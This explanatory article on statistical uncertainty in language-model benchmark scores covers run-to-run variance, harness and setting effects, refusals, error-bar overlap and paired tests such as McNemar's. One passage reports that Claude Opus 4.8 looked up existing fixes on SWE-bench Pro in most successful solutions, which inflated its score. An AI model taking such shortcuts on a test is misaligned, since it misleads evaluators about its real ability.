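The objection is correct when a claim is only about the questions on the test. Whether a model solved 29 of this year's 30 AIME problems doesn't depend on what other problems exist. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% on every run. On a 30-problem test, the usual formula gives a standard error of 9 points, but the right figure is zero for someone interested only in those 30 problems.

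Some researchers deliberately measure performance on only the given problems. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) had 20 models attempt each problem in four mathematics contests 80 times. They defined a model's true score as its average over those problems, so their intervals cover only the randomness in the answers. When such an interval separates two models on AIME 2025, it shows which one is better at those 30 problems. The same model came first by a statistically clear margin in all four contests, which is better evidence of general ability in contest mathematics than any single interval.

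A score's margin of error can be very different depending on whether the score is used to estimate a model's success rate on the benchmark's own questions or on new questions of the same kind. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 86.7%. Its 95% interval was 3.5 points wide for its true success rate on those 99 problems and 11.9 points wide for its success rate on new ones. Treating its 495 answers as if they came from 495 independent questions gave an interval 6 points wide, which was too wide for the first estimate and too narrow for the second.

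The intervals worked well for the fixed problems, but in simulations based on three of the models, they contained the average for new problems only 12% to 48% of the time.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on similar questions at large. They tested 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be better at GPQA Diamond's 198 questions even when it is unclear which is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

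A claim that models have converged in reasoning ability covers questions beyond the test, so it needs the wider interval. If another equally good set of 30 problems would change the conclusion, the conclusion applies only to the original set.

Even the wider interval assumes that the questions were drawn at random from the pool, which is rarely true of real benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used the newest LeetCode problems and acknowledge that treating them as a random sample is an idealization. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that their creators rarely did statistical testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and that 27% chose at least some of their material because it was convenient. If convenient questions are easier than others, scores will be too high, and the formulas above don't account for that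 error.

A score that generalizes to more questions of the same kind may still not generalize to reasoning ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a coding test made from problems on a popular tutorial site. The models that score highest are those that saw the site in training. Their scores are stable from run to run, and adding questions from the same site would narrow the intervals, but the test would still measure how well the models remember the solutions.

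## How far one model's score moves between runs and test settings

Averaging several runs reduces the random variation in a model's score. But the score also depends on the tester's choices, such as how long the model may think and what software surrounds it, and averaging more runs won't remove the effect of those choices.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have 94% and 6% at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Many testers also set top-p, which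 limits the choice to the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 90% of the probability.

One different token can change the rest of an answer, because the model builds on what it has already written. Reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard question, so two attempts have many chances to diverge. These models also tend to run at high temperatures. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the recommended range as 0.6 to 1.0.

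A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the software picks.

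Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 programming tasks. They paired three models with two sets of surrounding software and ran each of the six pairs ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pair. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. They warn that many reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

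### How much repeated runs can help

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's randomness. Let *x* be the probability that a model solves a given question on one attempt. If every answer is right or wrong, the model takes the test *K* times, and the test has *n* questions, then

Var(score) = (Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)] / *K*) / *n*

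Var(*x*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[*x*(1 − *x*)] is the variance of a single answer, averaged over the questions. That variance is largest for questions the model solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Adding questions reduces both, but adding runs reduces only the prediction noise.

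In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and E[*x*(1 − *x*)] is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance in a single run comes from the model's randomness. The last column gives the results of his formula for a test with 30 questions.

| Runs | Variance per question | Reduction from one run | Standard error on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | none | 9.1 points |
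| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | one third | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | one half | 6.5 points |
| 6 | 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9 | five ninths | 6.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | two thirds | 5.3 points |

Adding a second run helps more than adding any number of runs after it. More runs can't bring the standard error below 5.3 points, because the 30 questions stay the same.

Repeated runs can help even less on real tests, where models always or never solve many of the questions. In the LeetCode experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a model on average either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than usual for reasoning models. Repeated runs would probably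 help more at a higher temperature, or on a test with more medium-difficulty problems.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs, because a single run cannot show how much of the variance comes from the model. Beyond that, they advise spending the money on new problems. But new problems can be expensive, because someone has to write and check them. They estimate that a second run is worthwhile when adding a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating an answer.

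Repeated runs reduce the standard error much more when a claim concerns only the questions on the test. The Var(*x*) term then drops out, and ten runs cut the standard error by 68% compared with a single run.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. Suppose every question in his example has only two possible answers. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it finds likelier, so it always solves the questions it used to get right more than half the time and never solves the others. This removes the randomness but triples Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the old temperature, but more runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score itself. If the model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it averages 67% at a temperature of 1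 and 75% at zero.

### Twenty runs each of nine small models

The most detailed study of this variation on reasoning tests is *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran nine open-weight models with 20 random seeds each on three mathematics tests: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH-500 (500). The models had about 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a frontier model has.

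Hochlehnert and colleagues state that the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is too high for a standard deviation. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is at most 1/4, so if a model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed about 9 points. The 15-point figure is probably the distance between the best and worst runs. A later table in the paper gives standard deviations of about 2 to 9 points on AIME 2024 for models that scored above 10%. On MATH-500, all but two are below 2 points.

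Even the lower figures are large on such a short test. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a typical run scores one or two problems above or below the model's average, and a two-problem difference between models is 6.7 points.

The same study varied the test settings one at a time:

| What changed | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 points |
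| Computing cluster, five in all | up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another (AIME 2024) |
| Testing software, two packages | 4.5 points for one model and none for another (AIME 2024) |

Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but made the results less stable. The clusters had different chips and amounts of memory. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds on each, but some of the 8-point difference between clusters may still be chance. Elsewhere in the study, this family of models showed a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. If each cluster's figure is an average of ten runs with that standard deviation, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4 points even on identical machines.

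Variation on this scale can make a training method look better than it is. Several groups used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their published gains on AIME 2024 fell entirely within the original model's variation between runs. The groups also tested under very different conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the published settings for 21 models, in which the number of runs ranged from 1 to 64, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the output limit from 3,000 tokens to more than 32,000.

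Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested the models under the same conditions, with ten runs each on the AIME. The original model averaged 28.7%. The three versions of Open-RS, which had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, which is not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points, or about three times the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages. It also gained 8 points on AIME 2025. A gain can therefore be real even if it falls within the range of single runs. With only one run of each model, DeepScaleR would have scored below the original about 15% of the time.

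They advise using at least ten seeds on small tests such as the AIME and reporting the standard deviation along with the average. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, which accounts only for the model's randomness.

### Fifty runs of AIME 2025

Abdin and colleagues, the Microsoft team that built the Phi-4-reasoning models, ran larger and better-known models 50 times each on AIME 2025. The last column below gives the range within two standard deviations of the average, which should cover about 95% of single runs.

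| Model | Average of 50 runs | Standard deviation | Likely result of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 82.5% | 4.9 | 73% to 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 4.6 | 69% to 87% |
| o1 | 71.4% | 5.7 | 60% to 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 4.3 | 62% to 79% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1% | 6.3 | 51% to 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 5.8 | 41% to 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 51.5% | 5.8 | 40% to 63% |

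Abdin and colleagues describe even wider ranges for two of these models, 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 70% to 100% for o3-mini. Those ranges accompany a smoothed graph, and smoothing widens a range, so the standard deviations are a safer guide. The two models' average scores are still 31 points apart, a difference that would appear in almost any single run.

One run per model is too few to reliably rank models with similar averages. If single runs follow a bell curve, comparing one run each of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would put o1 ahead about 46% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 ahead about 35% of the time, and the two tied otherwise. Even o3-mini-high, which averages 4.5 points more than Phi-4-reasoning-plus, would score below it in about 18% of such comparisons.

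Averages of five runs, a common choice, vary less than single runs, but Abdin and colleagues report that two such averages for the same model can still differ by 5 to 10 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, two five-run averages would differ by more than 5 points about one time in six, and by 10 points or more very rarely.

### Frontier models in 2026

The models in these two studies are now old, and most are small. Published repeats for newer models usually have only three runs, and most are on other kinds of tests.

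The variation between runs has mostly been smaller. On *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 51.6% with a standard deviation of 1.0, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.3% with 1.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 40.8% with 0.7. Gemini was clearly behind on these tasks, but the 1.3-point gap between the other two is smaller than the standard deviation of GPT-5.4's runs.

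Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, because their scores may be close together by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.0 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.

A single run can mislead even when a model's scores vary only modestly between runs. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests models on chip design, ran each model once for its leaderboard, and Claude Opus 4.8 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.9 points (46.99 to 42.09). When scores were averaged over three runs, the gap was 1.2 points (46.18 to 45.01). Most of the leaderboard gap came from an unlucky run for Sonnet.

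Some measures vary more between runs than others, even for the same model and questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with exact quotations and ran the whole test three times. Claude Opus 5 scored between 98.0% and 99.1% on one measure, but 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% on another. On the second measure, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 points in the first run and 12 in the second.

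Test length also affects how much a score varies between runs. The developers of Jais 3, an Arabic-language model, ran it three times on every benchmark, and *Jais 3* (2026) reports that almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, had only 100 questions.

A model's score on a single task can vary far more between runs than its overall score. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents carry out office work in business software, a Gemini model scored 0.10 on an expense-reimbursement task in two runs and 0.70 in the third. A Qwen model went from 0.80 to 0.10 on the same task. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil every later step. Averaging over many tasks evens out much of this variation, but an average over a few dozen long tasks can still move by several points.

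Variation between runs also shrinks as a model approaches a perfect score. A model that always solves 29 of the 30 AIME problems and solves the last one half the time has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Such steady scores are weak evidence that the model is better than its competitors, which may be failing on the same last problem.

### Settings that shift a score

A confidence interval from repeated runs estimates how much a model's score would vary if the same tester repeated the same test in the same way, but another tester may get a very different score.

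Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times on the same 198 questions and got an average of 55% ± 3 points. The model's randomness cannot easily explain a 10-point gap. With 198 questions, randomness gives the score of a single run a standard deviation of at most 3.6 points, and the average of 16 runs a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. The rest of the ±3 points must come mainly from the choice of questions, which can't explain the gap because both testers used the same ones. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings, but could not identify them because testers often don't report their prompts and temperatures.

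Discrepancies of this size no longer seem typical of GPQA Diamond. In a later article, Epoch AI found that developers' scores on the test match those from independent runs. Epoch AI also tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures, and got averages from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and runs with identical settings varied about as much. The scores currently listed for Claude Fable 5.1 also agree closely, with 93.7% from OpenAI and 93.4% from Vals AI, a difference of less than one question.

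Settings matter much more when the model has to work through a task with tools. One such setting is the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its task and tools and carries out its actions. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company or machine that runs an open-weight model can also affect its score. Some hosting companies cut answers short, and one failed to pass on the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

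Limits on tokens or steps lower scores, because a model that reaches the limit gets no credit for an unfinished answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers near the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. They recommend a generous limit for every model, but what is generous for one model may be tight for another that writes three times as much. In one of OpenAI's own tests of hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 steps. OpenAI calls that score an artifact of the limit and says the model reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit the limits less often.

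The computing resources available during a test can also change a model's score. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the command-line test Terminal-Bench with six resource allowances, and the model scored 6 points higher with the largest than with the smallest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Extra capacity up to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it helped the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't.

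Access to information can matter even more than computing power. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, another programming test. In 63% of them, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened the gap between the two from 12.4 points to 19.0. The gap between two models can therefore depend on the test conditions, even when both models are tested under the same ones.

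### The adapter behind a score of 99.9%

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The same table listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%.

The figure for Astra came from a different harness. OpenAI says in a footnote on its page that it changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it confirmed the 99.9% in its own tests but got only 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models.

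OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, explains the two settings. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens the model wrote by a factor of six.

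ARC Prize now offers a "Provider Adapter" harness that does the same for any developer with such features. It published Astra's results with both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

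With the Standard harness, changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points, and the model scores higher with reasoning off than at low effort. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score. The effect of one setting can depend almost entirely on another, so a tester who varies only one at a time may miss most of it.

The adapter also cut the cost of the test, from $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7% to about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%, so more computing alone doesn't explain Astra's higher score.

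Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. It would be a mistake to compare Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, achieved without one. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead shrinks from 70 points to 32, which is still very large.

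The lead might disappear if Opus 5 also had a harness that suited it. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 completed every level in its harness and scored 99.95%. This is a vendor's own result, and it may not cover the same games as the official scores. If the result holds up, the two models are more than 30 points apart in one setup and tied in another. But a tie at almost 100% would show only that both can finish these games efficiently.

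Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* in December that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with the adapter.

### Refused questions and the choice of tester

Some models refuse biology or computer security questions that look dangerous, and testers handle refusals differently. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and solves 81 of the other 90. It scores 81% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if the tester leaves them out. The tester may also pass the refused questions to another model. If that model solves 8 of the 10, the score is 89%, but it combines the answers of two models.

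OpenAI's comparison table for Astra uses several of these methods. On a test of medical conversations, Claude Opus 5 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three other science tests because they refused most of the questions. On two more tests, the scores listed for Fable come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses all this in footnotes, but anyone who copies only the table will miss it.

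The table also gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, which favors lucky results. If six effort levels were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 2.5 points above the model's true level. A model with results at only one or two levels would gain less. Astra scored 99.9% at high effort but 98.6% at maximum effort, so luck may have played a small part in its highest score too.

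Using the best settings for each model is still a reasonable policy. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for every model, because one fixed value would favor some models over others. Epoch AI prefers a standard harness for comparisons, since adjusting it for each model can turn into tuning for the test. To find out what the best models can do, it recommends using the developers' own products. Whether models have converged could therefore depend on which policy the evaluator follows.

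Results for the current version of Terminal-Bench show how much the tester can matter even without an unusual harness. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7 points in Artificial Analysis's results but by only 2 in OpenAI's table (57.9% to 55.8%). The test has 66 tasks, so three or four tasks account for this 5-point discrepancy, which could come from the settings or from chance.

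## What overlapping error bars show about two models

Checking whether error bars overlap, as many readers do, can mislead them about how two models compare. The models may not be tied when the bars overlap, and one may not be better when they don't. It depends on what the bars stand for and whether both models answered the same questions.

### What the bars stand for

Most error bars show either one standard error on each side of the score, as in Epoch AI's main benchmark charts, or a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as long. Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most AI companies that plot error bars at all use one standard error. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals came from the evaluation group METR.

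Many charts show error bars without defining them. Arawjo's examples include Scale AI, which labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range", and Anthropic, which described one set as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrapping means redrawing from the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. Anthropic's label doesn't specify whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. If the procedure redraws only a model's attempts at each problem, the bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

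Some bars show the standard deviation between runs instead, which is more than three times the standard error of a ten-run average. If two models have ten runs each and their standard-deviation bars just touch, the model with the higher average almost certainly does better on those questions.

### The overlap rule

Suppose two models take separate tests of the same kind, and each score has a standard error of *s*. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

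The two scores' errors are independent, so they are seldom both large and in opposite directions. If each score has a standard error of *s*, the standard error of the difference is therefore √(*s*² + *s*²), or 1.41*s*, rather than 2*s*. The difference becomes significant at 1.96 times 1.41*s*, or 2.77*s*. Each 95% interval extends 1.96*s* on either side of its score, so the two intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92*s* apart. Any difference between 2.77*s* and 3.92*s* is significant even though the error bars overlap.

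Bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction. They separate at a difference of 2*s*, which is too small to be significant.

| What the bars show | Length to each side | Difference at which they separate | p-value when they just touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 1.00*s* | 2.00*s* | 0.16 |
| 83.4% interval | 1.39*s* | 2.77*s* | 0.05 |
| 90% interval | 1.64*s* | 3.29*s* | 0.02 |
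| 95% interval | 1.96*s* | 3.92*s* | 0.006 |

For two models that each score about 90% on separate sets of 198 questions, *s* is 2.1 points. Bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the scores are 4.3 points apart, the difference becomes significant at 5.9 points, and the 95% intervals stop overlapping at 8.4 points.

Checking whether error bars overlap works for intervals of about 83%, which stop overlapping just as the difference becomes significant. *Contrasting Diversity Values* (2013), a study of statistical methods for ecology, found that 84% intervals also work when they are longer on one side than the other, as intervals for scores near 100% are. But readers tend to assume that any error bar shows a 95% interval, so *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) recommends keeping 95% intervals and changing the rule. If two 95% intervals overlap by no more than half the length of one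 arm (the part on one side of the score), the p-value is about 0.05 or less. If the bars show one standard error instead, the same is true when the gap between them is at least one standard error. Both rules assume that neither model's bar is more than twice as long as the other's.

Statisticians have warned against the overlap check for decades. In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) found that whenever two 95% intervals are separate, the standard test also finds a difference, but that the standard test finds some differences the overlap check misses. They advised against using the check as a formal test unless the information for a better one is unavailable. According to Cumming, they also found more than 60 articles in health science journals that had relied on it. A 2026 guide for ecologists, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical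 Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, still lists it among common errors.

AI researchers rely on overlap too. In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding and correcting errors in financial texts. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from 57.1 to 60.0 and GPT-5's from 50.8 to 52.9, which they rightly took as strong evidence of a difference. They urged caution about the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro because those intervals overlapped slightly. But a slight overlap between 95% intervals usually means a p-value of 0.01 or 0.02, so a direct test would probably have found that difference significant too.

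Arawjo shows a chart with one-standard-error bars on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner, then doubles the length of the bars so that they overlap. The first version can make readers too confident in GPT-5.5's lead, but the overlap in the second doesn't show that the models are tied. A difference can be significant even if the 95% intervals overlap slightly, as Arawjo acknowledges in a footnote.

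### Why the same questions call for a paired comparison

The overlap rule assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. But most benchmarks use the same questions for every model, and a question hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. If a test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference changes little. So the difference is more certain than the separate error bars suggest.

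A paired comparison takes this into account by comparing the models question by question. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question, then calculates the average of these differences and its standard error. Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the two models' own standard errors and the correlation *r* between their question scores:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B))

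If both standard errors equal *s*, the standard error of the difference simplifies to *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). With no correlation, this is 1.41*s*, as before. With a correlation of 0.5, it is *s*, so a difference is significant above 1.96*s*, half the distance at which the 95% intervals separate. With a correlation of 0.8, a difference is significant above 1.24*s*.

At a correlation of 0.5, bars of one standard error work well as a visual test, because they separate at 2*s*. They are too lenient at lower correlations and too strict at higher ones, but a chart of separate scores does not show the correlation. The correlation varies between pairs of models. Two versions of the same model may agree on almost every question, so a one-point difference between them can be significant even if the same difference from a competitor's model is not. For this reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*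 argues that no single error bar per model can serve every comparison.

Correlations around 0.5 seem to be common. The same paper compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of a single score, as the formula predicts for a correlation of 0.5. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the observed one. For 40 pairs of models from an older public leaderboard, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.8.

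Pairing does not always change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The models' individual standard errors imply an unpaired standard error of about 1.6 points for a typical difference. Pairing reduced this to 1.28 points, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.4 between two models' scores on the same questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with either method, before correcting for the number of comparisons.

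Randomness in the models' answers limits how much pairing can help. When one model gets a question wrong by chance, the other is no more likely to do the same, so these errors don't cancel. Averaging many runs removes most of this randomness. The remaining variation comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions, and pairing can cancel much of it because the models tend to find the same questions hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one run each and no pairing, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

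Overlapping error bars can hide evidence of a difference between two models that answered the same questions. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (November 2026), Ali, Ahmed and Azim asked models to choose the right kind of doctor for 546 patients from the patients' own descriptions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 90.3%, with a 95% interval from 87.5% to 92.5%, and Grok 4.5 scored 88.3%, with an interval from 85.3% to 90.7%. Each score lies inside the other model's interval, and an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.28. But the models disagreed on only 23 patients, and Gemini was right on 17 of them and Grok on the other six, so a paired test gives a p-value of 0.035. Ali and colleagues ran four such tests, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.104, which is not statistically significant.

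### Two fictional models

Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how a fuller analysis can change the apparent winner. The numbers in parentheses are standard errors in percentage points, before any correction for related questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 65.5% (0.7) | 63.0% (0.7) | +2.5 |
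| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 83.6% (3.2) | 86.7% (3.0) | −3.1 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 75.3% (0.9) | 78.0% (0.9) | −2.7 |

Dreadnought seems to be the better model because it scores higher on two of the three tests, and by slightly larger margins. Miller then calculates the paired differences and corrects for the related questions in MGSM.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Galleon's lead (standard error) | 95% interval |
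|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.50 | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 0.64 | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 0.37 | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH is significant. (Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.6 for HumanEval from the numbers shown, not 2.1, but the conclusion is the same.) The models' separate 95% intervals overlap on MATH, so checking for overlap would have missed this difference.

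Pairing alone does not account for the reversal. Galleon's lead on MATH is significant even in an unpaired test, with a p-value of about 0.01. Dreadnought's lead on MGSM is also significant, with a p-value of about 0.03, in an unpaired test that treats all 2,500 questions as independent. Grouping the translations of each problem nearly doubles the models' standard errors, and pairing offsets only part of that increase. A tester who pairs the results therefore still has to correct the standard error of the difference for related questions.

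Miller says the fuller analysis would tend to lead a careful analyst to the opposite conclusion about which model is better overall. A safer, narrower conclusion is that Galleon is better at the kind of problems in MATH, but it is unclear from the other two tests which model is ahead. Dreadnought could still be the better choice for programming.

### A worked case on 198 questions

Suppose models A and B each take a 198-question test such as GPQA Diamond once. A gets 180 questions right (90.9%) and B gets 174 (87.9%), a difference of 3.0 points.

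| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 170 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 14 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 14 questions on which exactly one model was right. The other 184 don't favor either model. If A and B were equally good, each of the 14 questions would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. A won ten and B won four. The p-value is the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly in either direction:

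*p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.18

The numbers in parentheses count the ways B could win 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 14 questions. A would have had to win at least 12 of the 14 for the difference to be significant, and it did not.

The 95% interval for the difference uses the same counts. If A alone is right on *b* questions, B alone on *c*, and the test has *n* questions, then

SE(A − B) = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²) / *n*)

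Here the standard error is 1.88 points, so the interval is 3.0 ± 3.7, or about −0.7 to 6.7 points. An unpaired calculation would have given a wider interval, from −3.0 to 9.1 points.

A scored 3.0 points higher in this run, but the results do not show that A is better at questions of this kind, or that the two models are equal. A true lead of six points for A fits the data about as well as no lead at all. Claiming equality requires an equivalence test, with the margin fixed in advance. The p-value of 0.18 does not mean that there is an 18% chance that the models are equal, because the calculation assumes that they are.

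The coin-toss version of McNemar's test is exact. When there are many disagreements, testers often use an approximation based on the bell curve, and Chandrahas's software library switches to it at 25 disagreements. In a borderline case, the choice of version can determine whether a difference counts as significant. Kotawala compared two older models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on about 10,000 questions and found a difference of 0.46 points. The p-value was 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. Only the first is below 0.05, but the strength of the evidence is practically the same, so a report should give the difference and its interval, not just whether the difference is significant.

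### When only the totals are public

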